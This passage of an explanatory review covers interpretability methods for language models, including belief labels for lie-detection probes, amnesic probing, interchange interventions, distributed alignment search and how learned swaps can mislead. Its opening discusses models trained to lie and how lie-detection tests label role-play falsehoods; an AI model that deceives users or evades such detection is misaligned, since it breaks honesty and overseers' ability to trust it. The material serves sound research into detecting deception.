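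The simplest substitute for a belief label is the truth. Labelling "Paris is in France" as something the model believes assumes that the model knows it, which is reasonable for famous facts but useless for anything the model might be wrong about. Von Klinski and colleagues count a view as the model's default belief only if the model gives the same answer five times as a helpful assistant, and they discard questions where this answer is factually wrong. On the remaining questions, the truth, an assistant's usual answer and any belief the model may have are all the same. Jayabahu's argument about allies therefore applies here too, because a probe trained on these labels could be detecting any of the three.

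Researchers can also train a model to lie and label its answers as lies. But training a model to deny something might change what it believes, which would make the label wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds evidence for this concern, including failures of introspection in Llama 3.3 70B and mislabelled examples in one existing test. One remedy is to count an answer as a lie only if the model's written reasoning shows the belief that the answer contradicts, but this works only for models whose reasoning researchers can inspect.

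Whether a probe passes a test of lie detection can depend on how the test labels role-play. When a model playing a medieval physician says something false, von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie, because it contradicts what the assistant would normally say and could mislead a user just as badly. Gupta and colleagues test a medieval peasant character and count its false statements as honest, because they come from the limits of the character. A probe that flags both characters would pass one test and fail the other, and measuring its accuracy could not show which labels are right about the model.

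## Swapping internal states between two runs of a model

A probe can detect a variable that the model doesn't use, as happened with the one-layer Othello model. To test whether a model uses a variable, researchers can remove it or, more informatively, replace its value with the value from another run.

### Removing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed grammatical properties from BERT's final activations, which the model uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and deleted the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. If BERT had been using the property, its predictions should now be worse.

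As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions for each property. In this version of the experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any deletion was 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
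| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but deleting this information did not hurt performance. Probes were least accurate on grammatical relations, yet deleting those caused the largest drop. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in performance. Six is a small sample, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a decodable property can go unused, at least after the point of deletion. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

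The large drops are harder to interpret because deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves little information of any kind. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties, and for two of them the random deletions lowered accuracy more than the targeted ones. It then tested two methods that delete only one direction per label (41 for grammatical relations). Accuracy fell to 79% or 87% for grammatical relations, depending on the method, and to 65% or 71% for fine-grained parts of speech. Random deletions of the same size left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use these properties, but much of the original drop came from deleting other information along with them.

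Even cleanly deleting information from a model can show only that the model needs it. If deleting the information about Sally's belief made a model's answers worse, we still wouldn't know whether changing that information to "box" would make the model answer "box".

### Swapping a subtotal

To replace a value, researchers first need a prediction of what the replacement should do. They get it from a causal model, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes it from other variables. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, as in an example from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). One causal model of how it does this has an intermediate variable *S* for the subtotal:

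*S* = *a* + *b*, answer = *S* + *c*.

The network might work this way, or it might add the numbers in another order or all at once. To test the hypothesis, researchers propose an alignment, which assigns each variable in the causal model to a part of the network. The inputs and the output are easy to assign. *S* might correspond to the residual stream at the token for *b* after some layer, but researchers usually have to try many locations.

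They then carry out an interchange intervention. The base input is (1, 2, 3), whose answer is 6, and the source input is (4, 1, 2), whose answer is 7. In the causal model, the subtotal *S* is 3 for the base and 5 for the source. Replacing the base's subtotal with the source's changes the base's answer to 5 + 3 = 8.

The experimenter runs the network on the source input and saves the activations at the location assigned to *S*. They then run it on the base input, replace the activations at that location with the saved ones, and let the later layers continue. If the location holds the subtotal and the later layers add *c* to it, the network should also output 8.

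Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps for which the network and the causal model agree:

IIA = (number of pairs with *N*(*b*, *s*) = *C*(*b*, *s*)) / (number of pairs tested).

Here *b* is the base input, *s* is the source input, *C*(*b*, *s*) is the causal model's answer after the swap, and *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's. If each number ranges from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample of the pairs.

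A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tiny network that computes "*p* and *q*". One hidden unit mostly encodes *p* and the other mostly encodes *q*, but each also depends slightly on the other input. The network outputs "true" if the two units add up to more than 1. If the first unit's value comes from a run where only *p* is true (0.45) and the second's from a run where only *q* is true (0.50), the causal model has two true variables and outputs "true", but the network's total is 0.95, so it outputs "false". The network gets all four possible inputs right, but its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is only 81.25%.

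### Why 8 is better evidence than 7

If the network had answered 7 after the swap, it would have switched to the source's answer. This would show that the swapped location matters, but swapping many different locations could produce the same result. The table lists several things the location might contain that later layers use, with the answer the network should give in each case.

| What the location contains | Answer after the swap |
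|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 |
| *a* only | 9 |
| *b* only, or *c* only | 5 |
| *b* + *c* | 4 |
| *a* + *b* | 8 |
| *a* + *c* | 8 |
| *a* and *b*, stored separately | 8 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 7 |
| *a*, *b* and *c*, stored separately | 7 |

Swapping in an early layer that had only copied the three numbers would give 7, the source run's answer, and so would swapping in a late layer that already held the finished answer. Neither run produced an 8, so the swap can't have carried over a finished answer if the output is 8. To get 8, the network has to combine part of the source with part of the base.

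The output would also be 8 if the location held *a* + *c*, because *b* and *c* are both one lower in the source than in the base. With the source (4, 1, 7), the output would still be 8 if the location held *a* + *b*, but 13 if it held *a* + *c*. This is one reason to test many pairs. But however many pairs researchers test, swapping the whole location can't show whether it holds the sum *a* + *b* or separate copies of *a* and *b*, because replacing both copies always has the same effect as replacing their sum. To tell these apart, researchers have to swap only part of what the location holds.

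### Learning which subspace to swap

Swapping whole neurons can miss a variable that the network stores. Suppose two neurons together encode the subtotal along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and *c* along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6). For the base, with a subtotal of 3 and *c* = 3, their activations are (−0.6, 4.2). For the source, with a subtotal of 5 and *c* = 2, they are (1.4, 5.2). If later layers add the two encoded numbers, replacing only the subtotal should give 5 + 3 = 8, but swapping the first neuron gives 5.6, swapping the second gives 7.4, and swapping both gives 7.

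Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, solves this problem by learning which directions to swap. If *h*_b and *h*_s are the activations for the base and the source, the edited activations are

*h* = *h*_b + *PP*ᵀ(*h*_s − *h*_b).

The columns of the matrix *P* are *k* unit vectors at right angles to one another. Multiplying the difference between the two runs' activations by *P*ᵀ gives its component along each of these directions, and multiplying the result by *P* turns it back into a change in the activations. The part of the activations at right angles to these directions keeps its value from the base run.

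In the example, *P* has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). The activations in the two runs differ by (2, 1), which is a distance of 2 along this direction, so the edit adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The new activations are (0.6, 5.8), which encode a subtotal of 5 and *c* = 3, and the network outputs 8.

To find *P*, DAS starts with random directions and makes swaps on many training pairs. After each batch, it adjusts *P* to increase the probability that the network gives the causal model's answer. The network's parameters don't change. Researchers choose the layer and the number of directions *k*, usually by trying several, and should measure IIA on pairs outside the training set. If *k* equals the full number of dimensions, the edit replaces all of *h*_b with *h*_s, which is whole-state patching.

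Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. AABB and ABCD are therefore true, and ABCC is false. The proposed variables were whether the objects in the first pair match and whether those in the second pair do. A swap can produce an answer that neither run gave, even though only two answers are possible. If the base is AABC and the source is ABCC, both answers are false, but giving the base the source's value for the first pair (unequal) should make its answer true.

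DAS reached an IIA of 100% on its training pairs, while a search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. The team then searched within the subspace that encoded whether the first pair was equal, to see whether it held separate copies of the objects. Swapping only the first object's identity scored 51%, which is about chance. The network therefore seems to have computed the relation and discarded the objects' identities by that point.

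The same check gave a different result for BERT. Its task was to decide whether one sentence implies another when they differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS again scored 100%, for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But within the subspace it found, the team could swap the identity of a single word with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT evidently stored the two words separately, like the copies of *a* and *b*, rather than the relation between them.

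### Looking for the subtotal in GPT-2

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested the subtotal hypothesis on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors, then used DAS at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the model had apparently not begun to add. By layer 11, they could swap only the total.

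In the layers between, the subtotal of the first two numbers fitted better than the other two subtotals, but still only partially. Its better fit makes sense because GPT-2 can't use the third number while it processes the second. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose combining several causal models, using each for the inputs it describes best. The fit may also be partial because the model stores the subtotal in a form that a single subspace can't capture.

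A causal model whose only intermediate variable was the total scored 100% at every layer, including layers where no addition had taken place. This causal model always predicts that a swap will produce the source run's answer, so DAS could succeed by transferring all three inputs. Pîslar and colleagues rightly call it trivial. High accuracy is impressive only if the causal model's predictions could easily have failed.

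### Causal mediation

Researchers often swap a component's state without proposing what it represents, in order to find out how much of an input's effect passes through it. This is causal mediation analysis. If *m* is some measure of the output, then

total effect = *m*(source) − *m*(base),
indirect effect = *m*(base with the component's state from the source) − *m*(base).

If *m* is the answer itself, the total effect in the adding example is 7 − 6 = 1, and the indirect effect through the subtotal is 8 − 6 = 2. The total effect is smaller because it also includes the change in *c*, which lowers the answer by 1.

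Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat mediation as a special case of causal abstraction in which the causal model is just a chain from input to mediator to output. If everything passes through the mediator, every swap should give the source run's answer. Mediation is therefore good for finding where information flows, but a switch to the source run's answer doesn't show what the component computes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes a well-known use of mediation in which Meng and colleagues looked for where a model retrieves facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They disrupted the input so that the model no longer retrieved the fact, then restored individual states from a normal run to see which ones brought it back.

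### Which methods find known variables?

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods for locating variables in language models. The researchers knew which variables could solve each task, but not whether the models used them.

Their multiple-choice questions show how to design a test in which a swap should produce an answer that neither run gives. The proposed causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the right answer to the base question is option D, and the right answer to the source question is the second option, labelled X. Swapping in the source run's letter should make the model answer X, but swapping in its position should make the model answer B, the label of the second option in the base question.

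The benchmark also includes two-digit addition, where the variable is the carried 1, and questions about cities, where the test is to change a city's country, continent or language without changing the other two. Five methods competed:

- DAS, which learns its own directions
- a learned choice of individual neurons
- a learned choice of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most
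- a learned choice of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a long list
- whole-state patching

The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
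| Position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right option | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Carried 1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

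DAS had the highest average for every variable. This isn't surprising, because it is the only method that builds its directions using the causal model's predictions, while the others choose from a fixed set. The autoencoder features did worse here than plain neurons, even though researchers hope that such features will correspond to the model's own concepts.

Whole-state patching scored 100% for the letter at its best layer, but this means little because the expected answer is always the source run's answer. Its result for position in a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, is much more interesting: it scored 99% at the best layer, even though copying the entire state involves no learned choice of what to swap. The test set was small, but this seems to be very good evidence that Qwen computes the position before it retrieves the letter.

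No method convincingly found where the models store the carry in addition. For 17 + 25, the carry is 1, and replacing it with the 0 from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. Scores for Gemma-2-2B were at chance, and Llama's were not much better. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a nonlinear form.

Later results give some support to the first explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which one team added nonlinear steps to DAS. For Llama, this raised the average score for continent from 75% to 84%, for country from 58% to 70%, and for position from 77% to 81%. The only nonlinear version tested on the carried 1 scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method could itself learn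 the variable, as a flexible probe can, so the gains need further checks.

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) looked for carries in a small recurrent network trained to add four-digit binary numbers. DAS found them with 99.1% accuracy, so it can find a carry when a network has one in a convenient form. But that network reads the digits one pair at a time and is far simpler than Llama, which may well add in some other way.

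Chang and colleagues also retested the multiple-choice variables in Gemma-2-2B. DAS again did best, averaging 89.6% across the position and letter variables. Principal components reached 85.7%, autoencoder features 75.6% and neurons 72.5%, so the ranking of the weaker methods depends on the set-up. The full search with DAS took over eight hours. Chang and colleagues' method first compares the effects of swapping each layer with those the causal model predicts, then runs DAS only on the most promising layers. It scored 87.5% in 25 minutes.

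### How much a successful swap establishes

A high score applies only to the inputs that researchers tested. Mueller and colleagues leave out questions that the model gets wrong, so their results don't show what happens inside the model when it fails. The score also depends on which pairs of runs researchers choose. Chang and colleagues separately score pairs in which the variable differs and pairs in which it is the same, because a swap should have no effect in the second kind. Without separate scores, a method that disrupted the model in every case could look better than it is.

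A successful swap shows at most that, on the tested inputs, the network behaves as if it held the variable at that location. The location may instead store two words, which can behave like the relation between them. Other subspaces might pass the same test, and DAS can raise IIA even in very large random networks that have learned nothing.

This is still much stronger evidence than a probe can provide, and it bears on Harding's requirement that a representation can be wrong. After the swap in the adding example, the location holds 5, while the base's first two numbers add up to 3. The network then answers 8, the mistake a wrong subtotal would cause.

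## How a successful swap can mislead

A swap along a learned direction combines activations from two runs into a state that the model might never enter by itself. That state can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that plays no part in an ordinary run. DAS is especially likely to find such pathways because it searches a huge number of directions for one that gives the predicted answers.

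### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden units and simply outputs the number it receives. For an input *x*, the hidden units hold (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃.

The first unit holds a copy of the input, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. The output does depend on the second unit, but that unit is 0 for every input. Only the third unit carries the input's value to the output.

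Suppose the base input is 3 and the source input is 5, so the hidden units hold (3, 0, 3) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run. An experimenter swaps along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two states differ by (2, 0, 2), and the component of this difference along that direction is (1, 1, 0). Adding it to the base state gives (4, 1, 3), and the network outputs 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

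| What the experimenter swaps | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Third unit | (3, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Second unit | (3, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Direction halfway between the first and second units | (4, 1, 3) | 5 |

Interchange intervention accuracy can't distinguish the third unit from the halfway direction, because swapping either one makes the network output the source's number for every pair of inputs. Yet swapping both of the first two units in full doesn't change the output. Swapping along the halfway direction works only because it gives the second unit a value of 1, which no input does. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second unit's direction dormant. The swap takes information about the source from the disconnected direction and changes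 the output through the dormant one.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After Mary and John go to a store, for example, "John gave a bottle of milk to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write to the last token whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP of layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, is between these two groups. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it.

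Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the order of the names in the MLP's activations and, separately, in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 0% means no change, and one above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped at the last token | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
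|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP's activations removed almost half of the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping all the activations, including that direction, slightly increased the preference. The MLP has 3,072 activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations can't affect anything later. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream lost little of its effect in the same test, although the part removed there was chosen only because it doesn't affect the three main heads that pick the name.

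Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences had new names, objects and wording. In the most telling check, the MLP's weights were replaced with random matrices, and it was still possible to find a direction in the MLP's activations with an even larger effect. Evidently the original direction depends little on what the MLP learned.

The MLP direction changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, so it would have scored low on interchange intervention accuracy. The pattern was stronger for facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP layers that could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", and again the effect vanished without the disconnected part. They argue that this helps explain why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it.

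Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) quotes Wu and colleagues' view that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), Wu and colleagues also argue in their reply that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap, and that they depend on how one defines causality.

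Makelov and colleagues grant part of this. One could also describe the small network as having two directions that carry the input but whose effects on the output cancel. For the inputs 3 and 5, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 2, and a swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 2. In an ordinary run, the activations along these directions always change together, so neither effect shows up in the output. They also show that, after a rotation of the hidden units, the halfway direction looks like the one that really carries the input. The same rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the activations of different components, which makes this description less natural there.

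They still find cancellation the less likely explanation for GPT-2. Their analysis suggests that almost every MLP between two communicating components contains a direction like this, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs carried the variable twice with opposite signs. This seems right, but which description is correct matters less than it might seem for someone looking for intermediate variables, because under either one the MLP as a whole contributes almost nothing to the choice of name in an ordinary run.

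They advise using DAS on the residual stream, because everything the model computes at a position passes through it, and checking which components write to the direction and read from it. For the names, the heads in layers 7 and 8 do write to the direction that DAS found. That direction is also close to the one the later heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

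### When a part does more than the whole

The cancelling directions illustrate a general rule that Tanyel and Ayvaz prove. If an experimenter splits the difference between two states into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of swapping the parts add up to the effect of swapping the whole, to first order (treating the output as if it changed in proportion to the state). In the three-unit network, which is linear, the two halfway directions and the third unit have effects of +2, −2 and +2, which add up to 2, the change from 3 to 5. So if one direction has an effect of 3 and the whole state has an effect of 1, the rest of the state must have an effect of −2.

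The effect of a swap along one direction depends on two things. Let Δ be the difference between the two states, *w* the direction in which the output rises fastest, scaled by how fast it rises, and *d* a direction of length 1. Then

effect of *d* = (*w* · *d*) × (*d* · Δ).

Suppose the two runs' states differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output is the sum of the two coordinates, so *w* is (1, 1). Swapping the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only along the direction halfway between Δ and *w* raises it by 1.207, because this also moves the state by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which was the same in both runs. Swapping the rest of the state reverses that movement and lowers the output by 0.207. The halfway direction therefore has a larger effect than Δ, even though it describes the difference between the runs less accurately.

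If θ is the angle between Δ and *w*, the best single direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ).

The formula gives 1.207 at 45°. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output. At that angle, the formula gives about 3.3.

How much of this range a method uses depends on its training objective. DAS is usually trained to make the desired answer as probable as possible, which rewards a larger effect even after the swap has matched the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first swapped the last state before the output, where swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model, and each model's median was between 1.64 and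 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they kept the same starting directions but trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, its effect differed from that target by a median of only 3.0%, so most of the excess came from the objective.

DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state swaps at 16,489 of 18,221 locations earlier in the network, across six smaller models. At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

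Much of the excess over the whole-state swap inside the network comes from changes in attention. The last token's attention to an earlier word depends partly on that word's state, and changing that state along a learned direction can raise this attention even where swapping the whole state would not. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention at its values from the base run, 58% of the excess disappeared, while whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect.

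One of their examples is a film review given to Qwen2.5-0.5B: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source is a review with the opposite verdict. The table scales effects so that replacing the whole review has an effect of 1.

| Location | Direction found by DAS | Whole state | Share of the DAS effect lost when attention is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 3% |
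| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |

By layer 10, swapping the whole state of "cherished" has only a tenth of the effect of swapping the review, although from the DAS column alone it looks as if the model stores most of the verdict there.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend a check in three steps for any learned swap:

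1. Measure the effect of swapping the whole state at the same location, alone or together with one other part of the sentence.
2. Divide the learned effect by it. If the result is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the method and don't count it as extra evidence about the location.
3. If the whole state has no clear effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the location.

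They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held fixed. For each pair of inputs, this check needs at most five runs with a swap, and it needs no training, so there is little reason to leave it out.

On CausalGym, a benchmark of methods for locating grammatical variables, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps for six models and found that DAS led because its swaps had larger effects than whole-state swaps at the same locations, not because it had found better locations. This could change how people read published rankings. Interchange intervention accuracy can hide the excess effect, because it can't rise any further once every answer is right.

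A larger effect than the whole state's doesn't show that a direction is wrong, though. The direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%). In their three-unit network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden layer, so comparing it with that layer would not reveal the problem. The experimenter would have to compare it with the first two units.

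Swapping a part can also have a larger effect than swapping the whole without being misleading. This happened with the subtotal in the earlier adding example, because the third number, also a genuine variable, moved the answer in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for something similar in their data. Some sentence pairs changed the noun as well as its grammatical number, as with "senators" and "minister", so they made new pairs that changed only the number. DAS swaps still had a larger effect than replacing the input in all 84 cases.

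Their check therefore works best when the two inputs differ only in the variable under study. For the subtotal, one could use the sources (4, 1, 3) and (4, 1, 2) with the base (1, 2, 3). With the first source, swapping the whole state should have the same effect as swapping the subtotal, so a larger effect from the subtotal alone would be suspicious. But the predicted answer, 8, is also the source run's own answer, so a copied answer would pass too. The second source rules out a copied answer, which would be 7, but makes the comparison with the whole state unfair because the third numbers differ, so it seems best to use both sources.

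### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

DAS assumes that a variable lies in a flat subspace. A model might store it in a more complicated way, so researchers have also tried nonlinear versions. In these, the experimenter uses a reversible function to turn the activations into a new set of numbers, swaps some of these numbers, and then runs the function backwards.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if this function, or map, can be as complicated as one likes, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task matches any network under every interchange intervention, provided that

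- the number of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text,
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer,
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output,
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer, and
- the network solves the task.

They defend these assumptions as reasonable for real models, although the third can fail in theory. The result has a similar cause to the problem with unlimited probes. If the activations preserve the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute every variable of the algorithm from them and keep everything else in the spare neurons. After a swap, the map can put the network into whichever state produces the same answer as the algorithm. The network that adds *a*, *b* and *c* would then fit three different algorithms, which begin with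 *a* + *b*, *b* + *c* and *a* + *c*.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They returned to the small network that judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With linear maps, the fit with the two-comparison algorithm became much worse in the third layer, which suggests that the separate comparisons are no longer present in an accessible form. With nonlinear maps, the fit was almost perfect at every layer. The most complicated maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights.

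Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the task with Mary and John and an algorithm whose one intermediate variable is the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models, which can't do the task at all. These models don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training.

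One algorithm, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable, scored only about 50% with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the network does hold the object's identity and that the maps were too small to use it. In practice, a high score still requires a map that training can find, but the score is not evidence of a variable if the same kind of map also succeeds on an untrained model.

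One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, and in the 410-million-parameter model their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear representations, but they can't justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task. A ban on nonlinear maps would miss any variable that a model stores nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a direction to represent each symbol and the length along that direction to represent its position. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy, a problem they call the "non-linear representation dilemma".

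A second reply is to test the map on inputs that differ from the training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained the nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. This is encouraging, because a map that had found how the model represents the order of names should work with any names. The usual test on held-out examples would have missed the failure, since the map generalised to new sentences with familiar names. A convincing test for Sally's belief would change the characters, objects, containers and wording.

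### What else an explanation needs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They grant that the network implements every one of these algorithms in a minimal sense, because the maps would give an experimenter real control over its behaviour. But they argue that not every such claim explains what the network does.

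Two systems can use different methods to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The first system compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the results agree. The second works out the final answer directly from all four objects. It also compares the first pair, but doesn't use that result. An experimenter can still recover whether the second pair matches by checking whether the final answer agrees with the first comparison, so a suitable map makes the second system fit the first system's algorithm. But to change the first comparison under this map, the experimenter has to replace the function that computes the final answer, not just one stored value.

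Both systems implement the same algorithm under their minimal definition. But the second system reaches its answer without computing whether the second pair matches, so it has no intermediate variable for that under the definition used here. Similarly, a model might compute "basket" directly from the whole Sally story, and a flexible map could still make it look as though the model had first worked out what Sally saw.

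Geiger and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also predict behavior on new cases, since we rarely want to explain only a fixed list of answers. Suppose a child judges pairs of shapes and faces correctly, and we explain this by the algorithm with two comparisons. We should then expect the child to succeed with arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, either our explanation was wrong or the child's representation of sameness covers only some kinds of object. A map that exploits accidental details of the network doesn't support such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task, such as questions about prices in another currency.

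They also return to the requirement that a representation can be wrong. A network might compare pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. It is natural to call this a misrepresentation, but researchers can do so only if they have a reason to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, which fits the network slightly less well. An algorithm with the exception built in fits perfectly, and according to that algorithm the network has made no mistake. The best-fitting causal model is therefore not always the one that shows what a state represents.

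This account explains persuasively why simplicity and generalisation matter, but it doesn't give researchers a fixed rule for which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and task, and suggest that they will depend on how the system learns.

### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation can pass even strict criteria. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check for "the first but not the second" and for "the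 second but not the first".

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the main strategies in the field. In the first, researchers propose an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network, as with DAS. They tested only two algorithms this way, and both fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, each in several different places. In the second strategy, researchers look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then work out what its components do. Many circuits reproduced the network's answers without error, and individual circuits had several consistent interpretations.

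It isn't clear how much of this carries over to language models. "Exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, so there are at most 16 ordered pairs of inputs on which a wrong algorithm could fail. A task with thousands of varied inputs gives a wrong algorithm many more chances to fail. But a language model also has far more places to look, and nobody can check them all.

Some conflicts between explanations also matter more than others. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. If two circuits in a language model both computed what Sally saw and used it to choose "basket", researchers could still say that the model computes this variable, but they would be unsure where. If one explanation included Sally's belief and an equally good one did not, researchers could not tell from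 the swaps whether the variable exists.

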